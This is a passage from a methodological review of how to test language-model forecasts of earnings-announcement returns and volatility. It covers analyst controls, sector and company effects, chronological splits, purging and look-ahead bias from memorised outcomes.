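The accounting ranks helped on both days (t = 2.55 and 2.84). Analysts' views made almost no difference, except that adding them to the fuller prompt slightly worsened the next-day ranking (t = -2.12).

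The text signals may not have been independent of analysts' views. A model can fail to use the numbers in its prompt, or misuse them, and its score can overlap with the consensus even when the prompt omits it. The block also gave only the level of analysts' forecasts, which investors already knew, and not their recent revisions. Testing for overlap requires a regression that includes both the score and the analyst variables.

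A comparison with fitted forecasts comes closer to isolating what the text adds. Wang, Ji and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, on the accounting ranks and analysts' views from earlier years. From 2013 to 2024, its same-day rank correlation was 0.071, and adding text features raised it only to 0.074. The language model Qwen3-32B reached 0.101 with the same kinds of information and no training on returns. Qwen did clearly better, but this doesn't show how much the text contributed, because Qwen also had the accounting and analyst data. Neither method received the earnings surprise.

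The researchers also tested whether Qwen used the right company's accounts. They removed company names, tickers, dates and years from the text, then paired it with either the company's own accounting ranks or those of another company that filed on the same day.

| Input to Qwen3-32B | Same-day rank correlation | Next-day rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original text and ranks | 0.076 | 0.039 |
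| Masked text only | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Masked text and the company's own ranks | 0.072 | 0.028 |
| Masked text and another company's ranks | 0.049 | 0.011 |

The same-day correlation was 0.022 higher when Qwen was given the company's own ranks than when it was given another company's (t = 2.94), so Qwen did use the figures. However, more than half of that gap arose because the wrong ranks lowered the correlation by 0.012 compared with the masked text alone, while the right ranks raised it by 0.010. The same swap would be worth trying with the analyst block. If the scores stay the same with another company's consensus, the model is probably ignoring the consensus.

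The models also forecast earnings for the next quarter. The best of them beat the median individual analyst in only 40% to 43% of cases, even though their prompts included the consensus. When Wang, Ji and colleagues asked for an adjustment to the consensus instead of a complete forecast, more of the results fell within the range of analysts' forecasts, but the results were further from the earnings companies later reported. Closeness to analysts' forecasts is therefore a poor measure of accuracy.

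### Predicting what analysts do next

When the outcome is an analyst's next revision, the obvious baseline is the latest revision. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (Kim and Lim, 2026) tested text against this baseline using 41,640 reports by one brokerage on 1,807 US stocks. The brokerage raised a price target 37.4% of the time when its previous update had also raised it, compared with 23.4% when the previous update had left it unchanged. Any text that reveals the latest revision can therefore help to predict the next one.

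Kim and Lim removed the company's name and all mentions of the price target from each report. A language model then answered ten questions about the analyst's outlook on topics such as profitability and industry conditions, scoring each from -3 to +3. In each of 27 rounds, they trained a classifier on 36 months of reports and tested it on the next quarter. They included a report in the training data only if its next price target was already known when the test quarter began.

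They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen report followed by a change than to a randomly chosen report followed by no change, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictors | Next target raised | Next target cut |
|---|---|---|
| Current revision | 0.557 | 0.551 |
| Current revision and sector | 0.621 | 0.579 |
| Current revision, sector and ten text scores | 0.640 | 0.612 |
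| Current revision, sector and text embeddings | 0.658 | 0.630 |

The text scores added 0.019 for increases and 0.033 for cuts. The gain for increases would have been 0.083 if measured against the current revision alone, but more than three-quarters of that came from knowing the sector. The baseline still lacks the stock's recent return. Analysts often raise their targets after a share price has risen, so some of the remaining gain may come from reports that describe a rally.

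Kim and Lim cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Xiao and Zang. The tone of an analyst's report predicted the same analyst's later revisions, even after controlling for current revisions. They also cite Hu and Zhao's *Fin-Bias* (2026), in which analysts' explicit ratings influenced the ratings that language models gave. A model that reads analysts' reports may adopt their opinions, which is why Kim and Lim masked the price targets.

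Matera studied forecasts issued in the 15 days after earnings calls. The baseline model used 446 numerical variables, including accounting data, the announcement return and the earnings surprise. Adding embeddings of the managers' remarks, with all numbers masked, reduced the mean squared error by about 6% to 13% on the most recent 30% of the data.

To test whether the improvement was statistically significant, Matera used the Clark-West test, which compares a model with a larger version of itself. The larger model has more coefficients to estimate, and estimating useless ones adds noise to its forecasts. The test compensates for this by averaging:

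(error without text)² − (error with text)² + (difference between the two forecasts)²

The last term can make the result positive even if the text made the forecasts slightly less accurate, so researchers should also report the actual change in error, as Matera does.

The larger problem is the outcome Matera predicted, which was the difference between analysts' new forecasts and the earnings the company had just reported. If analysts expected earnings to grow by 15% both before and after the call, the outcome would be 15% even though nobody had changed their mind. The baseline did not include analysts' earlier forecasts for the same future years, so the text may have predicted beliefs that analysts already held, and the result does not show that the call changed them. Predicting the change from each analyst's last forecast before the call would fix this.

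### Analysts' actions before and after the event

A regression that leaves out analysts' revisions from before the event attributes the analysts' work to the text. But controlling for revisions made after the event can remove a real effect of the text. Suppose Ostrell's managers reveal a large new order on the call. The shares rise, and on Wednesday morning two analysts upgrade the stock because of the order. A regression that controls for the upgrades compares Ostrell with other companies that analysts also upgraded, which removes much of the measured value of the managers' words.

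The correlations in the earlier example could arise whether analysts revised their forecasts before the call or because of it, so the researcher needs the dates of the revisions to interpret a slope of zero. If the revisions came before the call, the slope means that the text added nothing to the forecasts. If analysts revised because of the call, the text could still have been the source of all the news.

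Whited and colleagues recommend a rule of thumb from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke that a good control was already fixed when the variable of interest was determined. They also warn that a bad control can raise R-squared considerably, so a better fit does not justify including it. Post-call price targets are a bad control because analysts change them partly in response to the share price, which means the targets contain some of the return that the regression is meant to explain.

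That rule applies when measuring the effect of the text. In a forecasting test, the cut-off is the time of the decision. Wednesday morning's upgrades came after Ostrell's call, so they do not belong as controls in a regression that explains the announcement return. But a forecast of drift made at Wednesday's close should include them, because investors knew about them by then.

Analyst actions on the day of the release are the hardest to place before or after it. Bradley and colleagues found that when IBES recorded a recommendation late, the average delay was 2.4 hours. An upgrade published at 15:00 on Tuesday could therefore be recorded at 17:24 and appear to follow Ostrell's 16:05 release. If the researcher cannot establish the order from newswires, they can run the test with and without that day's analyst actions and treat the result as insecure if it depends on them.

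### Whether recommendation changes carry news or follow it

Researchers disagree about how much new information analysts' recommendation changes contain. In *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions*, Altınkılıç and Hansen (2009) argued that analysts mostly react to events, downgrading after bad news and upgrading after good. They found that prices barely moved when the revisions came out, and concluded that the revisions usually told investors nothing new.

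Bradley and colleagues replied that the late IBES times described earlier had hidden the reaction to both upgrades and downgrades. After removing cases with overlapping news, they also found price jumps at 25% of recommendation changes and 16% of earnings announcements. But they corrected the times of only 305 recommendations, all of which newswires had reported. Those were probably more newsworthy than average, so the typical recommendation change may move prices less.

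*Do Analyst Stock Recommendations Piggyback on Recent Corporate News?* (2015) compares the direction of analysts' recommendation changes with the company news that preceded them. Only 27.9% of the changes agreed with the news. This is strong evidence against simple repetition, although a change in the opposite direction can also be a response to the news. For example, an analyst might downgrade a stock after good results because its price has risen too far.

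Timing alone also does not show whether analysts add information or only repeat the news. *Why do analysts revise their stock recommendations after earnings announcements?* (2015) proposes that analysts issue recommendations when investors most want them, which would also make recommendations cluster after earnings. *Information Interpretation or Information Discovery* finds that investors value forecast revisions more when they come promptly after company disclosures. An analyst can add information by explaining what public news means.

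Revisions made before the decision time belong among the controls whether they contained original research or repeated a press release, because investors could already see them. That question matters more for drift. If upgrades move prices, part of the return in the weeks after a call may be a reaction to analysts' later reports.

To see how much of the drift occurs on days when analysts changed their recommendations, the researcher can measure it again without those days. If the drift disappears, the text may have predicted the changes, and prices moved when analysts made them. That would still be a successful forecast, provided the signal came before the changes. Presenting the drift measured without those days as a trading result would be a mistake, though, because nobody could have known in advance which days to leave out.

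## Separating company, sector and year effects from what the text says

An earnings release also reveals which company wrote it, what industry the company is in and roughly when it was written. A model can score well using these clues alone. Suppose 100 software companies and 100 banks report results in the same year, and 70% of the software stocks rise but only 30% of the bank stocks do. A classifier uses words such as "subscriptions" and "deposits" to predict a rise for every software company and a fall for every bank.

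| Sector | Rose | Fell | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70 | 30 | All rise | 70% |
| Banks | 30 | 70 | All fall | 70% |

The classifier is right 70% of the time in a sample where half the stocks rose. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with the outcomes, which would be extraordinary for a forecast of returns. Yet it has no skill within either sector, because it makes the same prediction for all 100 software companies, including the 30 that fell. If 70% of banks rise the next year and only 30% of software companies do, its accuracy falls to 30%.

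### Company identity in earnings calls

A model can also recognise individual companies. This matters most for volatility, because some stocks always move more than others. Yu and colleagues built their DEC dataset, which has 20 calls from each company, partly to measure this effect. The task was to forecast the logarithm of a stock's volatility over the 3, 7, 15 and 30 days after its announcement.

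Researchers compared transcript models with two baselines that need neither text nor training: the average volatility after all companies' earlier announcements, and the average after the same company's earlier announcements. They also trained a small neural network on random numbers in place of transcript embeddings. In one version, all of a company's calls shared the same random vector, which identified the company but contained nothing from the transcript. In the other, each call had its own random vector.

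| Forecast | Uses text | Can identify the company | Mean squared error, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company's past average | No | Yes | 0.252 |
| Embeddings of Gemini's summaries (best of six embedding models) | Yes | Yes | 0.260 |
| One random vector per company | No | Yes | 0.265 |
| Gecko embeddings of the transcripts (worst of the six) | Yes | Yes | 0.269 |
| All companies' past average | No | No | 0.307 |
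| One random vector per call | No | No | 0.323 |
| Gemini's direct forecast | Yes | Yes | 0.339 |
| GPT-4o's direct forecast | Yes | Yes | 0.345 |

The random company vectors did about as well as the real transcripts. When the vectors no longer identified the company, the error rose by more than a fifth.

The older datasets, EC and MAEC, have only about two calls per company, so Yu and colleagues added five years of earlier price history for the baselines. The table also includes KeFVP, an earlier model that combines transcripts with past volatility.

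| Forecast | EC | MAEC, 2015 | MAEC, 2016 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company's past average | 0.296 | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.257 |
| All companies' past average | 0.367 | 0.283 | 0.229 | 0.293 |
| Embeddings of Gemini's summaries | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.258 |
| KeFVP | 0.300 | 0.204 | 0.318 | 0.274 |

Here the same-company baseline has the best average, by 0.001, but does not come first on any single dataset. These figures also use the original volatility windows, which are often misdated.

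Two further checks on DEC suggest that the embeddings mostly encode the company. With OpenAI's embeddings, the average similarity between two calls was 0.90 within a company and 0.70 across the whole dataset, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The transcript models' forecasts had correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 with the same-company average, depending on the model and year, compared with 0.18 or less for the network trained on one random vector per call.

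The evidence is strong that a transcript model can reach its usual accuracy just by recognising the company, but weaker that the company average is more accurate than the model. Yu and colleagues ran each model once, and in 2023 the company average, the random company vectors and the Gecko embeddings all had an error of 0.242. They also chose companies from the largest holdings of sector funds and kept only those with 20 complete quarters. Such companies may have unusually stable volatility, which would favour the company average. The main comparison sets text against the company average, so it does not show whether adding text to that average would improve the forecast.

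### Whether later studies have answered the problem

*MM-FinEval* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 2,045 earnings calls from 2019 to 2022. Some models received slides or audio as well as the transcript. The paper cites DEC, but its main results include no baseline based on past volatility or company identity. The highest correlation with later volatility was 0.44, for GPT-5.4 over seven days, and a model could achieve part of that by identifying companies that are usually volatile.

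The other measures are inconclusive. Many models had a "directional accuracy" near 100% for volatility, but volatility is never negative, so this only means that they predicted a positive number. The best average absolute error over 15 days was 0.0085, but predicting the same value for every call would probably have given an error of 0.008 to 0.009, since volatility had a standard deviation of 0.0117 in the sample.

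*More Mentions, Less Information?* (Zheng, 2026) forecast the next trading day's volatility from posts on Reddit's WallStreetBets forum, using 202,145 combinations of stock and day. Forecasts from embeddings of the posts had an R-squared of 0.13. For companies that had appeared in the training data, a baseline that used only the company's identity reached 0.32.

Zheng then added the embeddings to a standard forecast based on the stock's average volatility over the past day, week, month and quarter. This reduced the mean squared error by 1.22%, and the gain was almost the same after controlling for the company. To test whether the gain depended on what people wrote on a particular day, Zheng shuffled each company's embeddings among its days within the same year. Used alone, the shuffled embeddings kept about 90% of the original R-squared, but they no longer improved the forecast based on past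 volatility. Most of the embeddings' apparent accuracy therefore came from the company or the year, and only the small gain over past volatility came from the day's posts.

Even that gain may come from posts that describe a price jump that has just happened rather than predict one. The gain also shrank from 1.72% in 2015–2019 to 0.10% in 2020–2022. Researchers could run the same tests on earnings calls, although a company has only about four calls a year to shuffle.

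Company identity can affect return forecasts too. In *The Information Content of News Embeddings*, Chun He (2026) split embeddings of news headlines into the type of event, the company's identity and a remainder. The historical average return after each type of event, such as an analyst downgrade, predicted next-day returns better than the full embeddings did. At longer horizons, company information from news more than three years old still predicted returns when the embeddings came from the language model Llama-2, which a slow reaction to this month's news cannot explain. Part of the result may reflect what Llama-2 learned about later outcomes in training, because most of its advantage over an older model disappeared by Llama-2's knowledge cutoff.

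### News from companies that report earlier

Sector effects also arise because one company's results move the share prices of others in its industry. Accounting researchers call this information transfer, and George Foster documented it in 1981.

When a company reports earnings, its competitors' share prices do not always move by the right amount. Thomas and Zhang (2008), in *Overreaction to Intra-industry Information Transfers?*, found that the more a late reporter's shares rose on its competitors' results, the worse they tended to do when it reported its own. But Ramnath (2002) and Thomas and Zhang also found that a late reporter's shares do better when it reports if the competitors' own shares rose on their results. *Private Information Production and the Efficiency of Intra-Industry Information Transfers* (2025) describes these findings as a puzzling combination of overreaction and underreaction.

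A regression can include both effects:

AR_i = a + u PEER_i + v OWN_i + b TEXT_i + e_i

AR_i is the company's announcement return, PEER_i is the average announcement return of competitors that have already reported, OWN_i is the company's own return on those competitors' reaction days, and TEXT_i is the text signal. The earlier findings imply that u is positive and v is negative.

Neither coefficient is likely to be constant. *On the efficiency of intra-industry information transfers* (Chung, Hrazdil and Trottier, 2015) found that the overreaction had faded as US markets became more efficient. *Overreaction or Underreaction to Intra-Industry Earnings Information Transfer* (Cheng, Fang and colleagues, 2022) found in international data that investors overreact when competitors' earnings are an imprecise guide to the company's own, and underreact when the guide is precise. A researcher should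 therefore estimate u and v on recent announcements made before the test period.

The time at which each competitor reported determines whether its news belongs in a forecast. Suppose a model forecasts Ostrell's announcement return at 15:30 on Tuesday 27 April, 35 minutes before the release:

| Competitor's release | What the forecast can use |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 20 April, 16:05 | The release and the full announcement return, complete at Wednesday's close |
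| Tuesday 27 April, 7:00 | The release and the return up to 15:30, but not Tuesday's closing price |
| Tuesday 27 April, 16:01 | Nothing, even though it came out before Ostrell's release |
| Thursday 29 April, 7:00 | Nothing |

A sector average for the whole quarter would break this rule because it includes competitors that had not yet reported. The list of competitors also has to be the one in use at the time. In 2018, for example, a widely used industry classification moved Alphabet and Facebook from technology to a new communication services sector.

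Competitors' news also changes analysts' forecasts. In US data from 2003 to 2021, the 2025 study found that forecasts for late-reporting companies became 24.9% more precise after the first competitor reported. An earnings surprise measured against a consensus built before that report would include some of the competitor's news.

Kovacs (2016), in *Intra-Industry Information Transfers and the Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, found that later reports from the same industry influence a company's drift when they confirm its initial earnings surprise. If Ostrell's shares keep rising in May because two competitors also report strong sales, a model that forecasts the rise may have detected a sector trend. The forecast could still be useful, but it would not show that the model had picked up something specific to Ostrell.

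### Comparing companies with the right peers

The simplest remedy for a sector shock is to subtract the average return of the other companies in the sector over the same window:

sector-adjusted return_i = r_i − (sum of the other companies' returns) / (n − 1)

Here r_i is the company's return and n is the number of companies in the sector, including the company itself. If Ostrell gains 5.9% and the rest of its sector gains an average of 1.4%, its sector-adjusted return is 4.5%. The adjustment may remove some of the reaction to Ostrell's own news, because that news can move competitors' shares.

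It also changes only the returns, so the text scores can still differ between sectors because, say, software executives sound more cheerful than bankers. A regression should therefore adjust the scores for sector averages as well.

Within-date rank correlation compares only companies with the same reaction day. The researcher ranks the companies by score and by return, calculates the correlation between the two rankings for each day, and averages it over days. Without ties, the formulas are:

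ρ_d = 1 − 6 Σ (p_i − q_i)² / (n_d (n_d² − 1))

average rank correlation = (ρ_1 + … + ρ_D) / D

Here n_d is the number of companies on day d, p_i and q_i are a company's ranks by score and return, and D is the number of days. When companies tie, the researcher gives them their average rank and calculates an ordinary correlation between the ranks. The researcher excludes days with only one company.

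A general rise in the market cannot improve this measure, because it leaves the order of the returns unchanged. A sector shock still can, as in this example of four companies with the same reaction day:

| Company | Score | Return | Score rank | Return rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software A | 0.8 | +3% | 4 | 3 |
| Software B | 0.7 | +5% | 3 | 4 |
| Bank A | 0.4 | −4% | 2 | 1 |
| Bank B | 0.3 | −2% | 1 | 2 |

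Each company's two ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. But within each sector, the company with the higher score had the lower return, so the correlation is −1.

The solution is to rank companies only against others in the same sector with the same reaction day, but many of these groups will be small. If there is no real relationship between the predictor and returns, the rank correlation for a group of n companies has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five companies and 0.1 for 101. Researchers can set a minimum group size or give larger groups more weight, provided they choose the rule in advance. They can also group companies by sector and week, but must then adjust each return for its own day's market move.

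Weighting can change the result considerably. Zheng's gain from text was 1.22% when each date had equal weight, but 0.69% when each stock-day pair had equal weight.

All of these comparisons leave lasting differences between companies in place. A company fixed effect removes them by giving each company its own intercept, which is equivalent to subtracting the company's average from both its scores and its returns. The remaining relationship shows whether a company's returns are higher than usual when its text scores higher than usual.

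In a forecast, the company's average can include only earlier announcements. An average of two or three returns is very noisy, so researchers usually shrink it towards zero:

company effect = n / (n + k) × average past error

Here n is the number of past announcements, the average past error is the average amount by which the company's returns exceeded a forecast that leaves out the company effect, and k is a constant chosen using earlier data. If Ostrell's returns have exceeded that forecast by an average of 2% over four announcements and k is 12, its company effect is 0.5%. A company with no past announcements has a company effect of zero.

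| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sector-adjusted returns | The sector's average price move | Sector differences in the scores, and lasting company differences |
| Within-date rank correlation | Price moves shared by all companies that day | Sector and company effects |
| Sector-by-date comparison | Price moves shared by the sector that day | Lasting company differences |
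| Company fixed effects | Lasting company differences | Sector shocks, and changes in the company over time |

For returns, a sensible main test is the rank correlation within each sector and date. A second version also adjusts for the company's past average. For volatility, the company's past average matters more and belongs in every comparison.

### Why separate sector and year controls are not enough

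Many regressions include one indicator variable for each sector and another for each year. These controls would miss the shock in the opening example if the pattern reversed in the second year:

| Share of stocks that rose | Year 1 | Year 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Banks | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two sectors have the same average, and so do the two years, so a regression with separate sector and year indicators predicts 50% for all four combinations of sector and year and does not remove the shocks. A model that learns from the text to favour software in year 1 and banks in year 2 will still appear to have skill.

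The regression needs a separate indicator for each combination of sector and year. These may still be too coarse, since a banking crisis in March can make the rest of a sector's year very different from its start. Indicators for each combination of sector and quarter, or sector and reaction day, remove more of these shocks but leave fewer companies to compare in each group.

A researcher explaining past returns can estimate company, sector and year effects from the whole sample, but a forecaster cannot. The effect for 2024, for example, depends on the average return in 2024, which nobody knew in April of that year. If 60% of stocks rose after their announcements in 2024, a model that uses the year's effect can predict a rise for all of them and be right 60% of the time.

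The researcher can still use same-day returns to score a forecast after the event. Subtracting the sector's return over the window from the stock's gives the return from buying the stock and selling its sector short, a trade that was possible at the time without knowing either return in advance. Subtracting an average for the whole year does not correspond to any such trade, because the average includes returns from months before and after the announcement.

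### Splitting the data

How a researcher splits the data into training and test sets determines which of these patterns a model can reuse. A random split puts software companies from the same year in both sets, so the classifier in the opening example would still score 70%. A chronological split, which trains on year 1 and tests on year 2, would reveal the problem because the score would drop to 30%. Testing on companies absent from the training data would not reveal it if they came from the same sectors and year.

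| Split | Patterns the model can't reuse | Patterns it still can |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Quirks of individual announcements | Company, sector-by-year and same-day effects |
| Chronological | Shocks specific to the training years | Lasting company and sector differences |
| Unseen companies, same years | Effects specific to the training companies | Sector-by-year and same-day effects |
| Unseen companies, later years | Training-year shocks and effects specific to the training companies | Lasting sector differences |

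A forecasting claim requires a chronological split, and unseen companies make a useful additional test. In Zheng's study, which used rolling chronological splits, adding text reduced the error by 1.18% for companies in the training data and by 1.26% for those outside it. The gain therefore did not depend on having learned about particular companies from the training set. (A split cannot remove what the language model learned in its original training.)

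A worse result on unseen companies is hard to interpret, because those companies may differ from the training companies or the model may have had less training data. A fairer comparison is to keep the test announcements fixed and train the model twice, once with earlier earnings calls from the test companies and once with the same number of calls from other companies.

The validation set, which researchers use to choose a model's settings, needs the same care. Yu and colleagues tested DEC models on each quarter in turn, but randomly divided the data from earlier quarters into training and validation sets. This did not leak the test quarter, but it allowed data from the same quarter to appear in both sets, so the validation results could favour a model that had learned effects specific to those quarters.

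### Purging and embargo for overlapping windows

When returns are measured over several weeks, training returns can overlap the test period even if the data are split by announcement date. Suppose a researcher measures drift over 30 calendar days and tests on announcements from 1 July to 30 September. The return for a training announcement on 15 June runs to 15 July, so it shares two weeks of market news with the first test announcements, and a forecaster on 1 July could not have known it.

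Purging removes training announcements whose return windows overlap those in the test set. An embargo also removes training announcements for a short period after the last test window. The embargo matters in cross-validation, where the researcher tests on each part of the data in turn and may train on later data as well as earlier, because an announcement just after the test period can have inputs, such as the past month's return, that contain part of the test outcome.

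In this example, the last test window ends on 30 October, and the researcher adds a ten-day embargo:

| Training announcement | Return window ends | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 19 June | Keep |
| 15 June | 15 July | Purge, because it overlaps the first test windows |
| 20 October | 19 November | Purge, because it overlaps the last test windows |
| 4 November | 4 December | Remove under the embargo, which runs to 9 November |
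| 16 November | 16 December | Keep in cross-validation, but not in a forecasting test |

The embargo should be at least as long as the longest lookback period of any input. If the model uses returns over the past 30 days, a ten-day embargo is too short.

A forecasting test trains only on the past, so it needs purging but no embargo after the test period. Purging removes very little training data when the target is a one-day announcement return, but almost a whole quarter when the target is drift over 60 trading days, and the simulated forecaster has to work without that quarter.

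### Dividing a return into its sources

A trading test can fail in a similar way if a portfolio earns its return from the market or from a popular type of stock. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, measured how much of the return came from such sources for ten language-model agents trading large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. They hid company names and dates to limit the use of memory. The agents saw only prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them, not earnings text, but the same way of dividing returns would work in a test that used it.

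For each day, Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression across all the stocks:

r_it = c_t + x_i1 λ_1t + … + x_i9 λ_9t + e_it

Here r_it is the return of stock i on day t, and c_t is the return common to all stocks. The nine x values measure the stock's style, such as its recent momentum, volatility and liquidity, using only earlier data. Each λ is the return that day to one style, and e_it is the part specific to the stock. Weighting each term by the agent's holdings and adding up over the days gives the sources of its return:

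| Agent | Common | Style | Stock-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% | +70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% | +51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% | +36.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% | −23.7% |

Qwen earned the most, but only because of the market and the styles of stock it held. Nine of the ten agents lost money on the stock-specific part of their returns, and the tenth, Claude, gained almost nothing. The totals differ from those on the benchmark's leaderboard, where GPT-5.5 gained 61.3%. This may be partly because the leaderboard uses the median of several runs and the decomposition uses their average.

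The nine styles do not include sectors, so a lucky bet on one industry would count as stock-specific skill. A test of earnings text should add an indicator for each sector to the daily regression. It should also estimate the style returns from companies that are reporting, since the predictors that Engelberg and colleagues studied earn far more on announcement days.

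## Measuring whether the language model already knows the outcome

A chronological split does not help if the language model's original training data included the outcomes. The model's score for an old earnings release may then reflect what happened next.

### How an outcome enters the model

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct continuation more likely. Suppose the training data includes Ostrell's press release of 27 April, a news story from the next day about the jump in its share price, and an autumn article that calls the quarter a turning point. The model may not be able to repeat any of these texts, but its weights now link Ostrell and that spring with success.

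On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020. The model's estimated probability that the shares had risen was about 99.99%.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define the problem by splitting an outcome into two parts:

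Y = μ(X) + ε

Here μ(X) is the best forecast possible from the text X and what people knew at the time, and ε is the remainder. By definition, nothing available at the time could predict ε. A correlation between a model's forecasts and ε is look-ahead bias, because the model must have used later information.

Cutting the prompt at a past date removes later information from what the model reads, but not from its weights. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might call it optimistic, while a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis might call it negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. That knowledge would not change a copied earnings-per-share figure or a count of words from a fixed list, but it could change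 a rating of a call's tone or a selection of its main risks, so most prompted text signals are exposed to this problem.

### The first direct evidence

Sarkar and Vafa looked for words that a model could not have produced without later information. They gave Llama-2 70B the opening remarks of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. They instructed the model to consider only information up to the call. Even so, 6.8% of the answers mentioned COVID-19, a name that did not yet exist. Without the instruction, 12.2% mentioned it.

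When the researchers gave the model earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked about risks in 2020, 8.0% of its answers contained "pandemic" or "disease outbreak", compared with 2.2% when they used calls from autumn 2018 and asked about 2019. Hindsight may also have affected which ordinary risks the model chose. For Zoom, it predicted more competition as companies moved to remote work. That was a reasonable forecast in 2019, but it was much easier to make for a model trained on text from 2020.

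The test can prove a leak but cannot rule one out, because a model can use what it knows about 2020 without naming the virus. Most earnings reactions also have no telltale word to search for. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore asked models directly for past values, mainly using a version of GPT-4o with training data up to October 2023. Its average error for the daily close of the S&P 500 was 0.61% from 1990 to September 2023 and 16.9% afterwards.

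The model's memory of individual stocks depended heavily on company size. For month-end prices from 2014 to September 2023, its answers implied the right direction of change 79.5% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 48.6% for the smallest fifth. Memory is therefore more likely to affect tests on large companies.

The errors shrank when the researchers added the previous two months' prices to the prompt. They take this as a sign that a question without those prices draws out only part of what a model has stored. However, last month's price is a good guess at this month's. With the added prices, the model got the direction right about as often after the cutoff (72% to 76%) as before it (74% to 76%), so the improvement may not come from memory.

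These tests still give only a lower bound on what the model knows. A correct answer shows that the information is in the weights, but when the model fails a question, a different question might have drawn the information out.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. When the instruction was only in the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the quarters it answered from 2011 onwards. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the refusals do not show that the information was gone.

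### A recall measure for each event

Gao and colleagues go further and test whether a model's memory affects its forecasts from text. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the stock had closed up or down that day. They included no news in the prompt and instructed the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall.

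Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. The researchers read off the probabilities of the three permitted answers and calculated two numbers:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

recalled direction = P(up) − P(down)

If the probabilities are 0.60 for up, 0.15 for down and 0.25 for unknown, recall is 0.75 and the recalled direction is 0.45. Recall is the probability that the model names a direction, whether or not the direction is right.

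They then checked whether the recalled direction contained real information. Across 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, the recalled direction predicted the stock's return on the day in question (t = 3.53), although the model was given only a name, a ticker and a date. The relationship came entirely from the half of the sample with higher recall.

To see whether this memory also affected the forecasts, they had the model label each headline good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the stock, and ran this regression:

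r_i,t+1 = a_i + d_t + f SIGNAL_it + g RECALL_i,t+1 + h (SIGNAL_it × RECALL_i,t+1) + e_i,t+1

Here r is the next day's return, a_i and d_t are company and date effects, and SIGNAL is the label. The coefficient f is the signal's effect when recall is zero, and h is the extra effect when recall is one. If the model uses remembered outcomes to label headlines, its labels should predict returns better when recall is high, so h should be positive.

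The second application used 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. The model read the first 1,000 words of each call and predicted whether the company would raise or cut capital spending, on a five-point scale from −1 to +1. The outcome was capital spending two quarters later as a percentage of assets, and the recall question was about spending in that quarter.

| Result | Headlines and returns | Calls and capital spending |
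|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Effect of one unit of signal, without recall in the regression | 0.21 points (t = 12.18) | 0.55 points (t = 16.69) |
| Effect at zero recall | 0.14 points | 0.53 points |
| Extra effect at full recall | 0.16 points (t = 3.64) | 0.51 points (t = 2.01) |
| Extra effect per standard deviation of recall | 0.067 points | 0.065 points |

The averages suggest much more contamination for headlines than for calls, although the last row looks similar for both. If the whole extra effect comes from memory, then at average recall memory would supply 0.16 × 0.41, or about 0.067 points, a third of the headline signal's effect. For calls, it would supply about 0.014 points, or less than 3% of the effect. The true share for calls could be higher, because a transcript may trigger memories that a name and date alone do not.

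Recall fell sharply after December 2023, the model's stated cutoff, averaging 0.000007 for 7,568 headlines from 2024. The extra effect was no longer statistically significant for headlines (t = 1.06) or for calls (t = 1.35).

The headline signal itself still predicted returns in 2024, and its coefficient rose to 0.44 points, about twice the earlier figure. A researcher who compared only performance before and after the cutoff would have found no sign of memory. Sarkar and Vafa warn about such comparisons because returns can be easier to predict in one period than another.

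### Memory or prominence

The regression can also give a positive result for a model that uses no memory. Suppose a good headline about a major event raises a stock by 0.30%, while one about a minor event raises it by 0.14%. If the model answers the recall question more often for major events, its signal will look stronger where recall is high. Company and date effects don't solve this, because they remove differences in average returns, not in how strongly returns respond to news.

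Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* that a model's willingness to answer depends partly on how well known the company is. They asked language models for companies' annual revenue, using a dataset of more than 197,000 cases. When a company was ten times larger, Llama-3-70B had about 2.7 times the odds of giving a correct answer, but also about 20% higher odds of giving a wrong one, meaning a figure at least 10% off.

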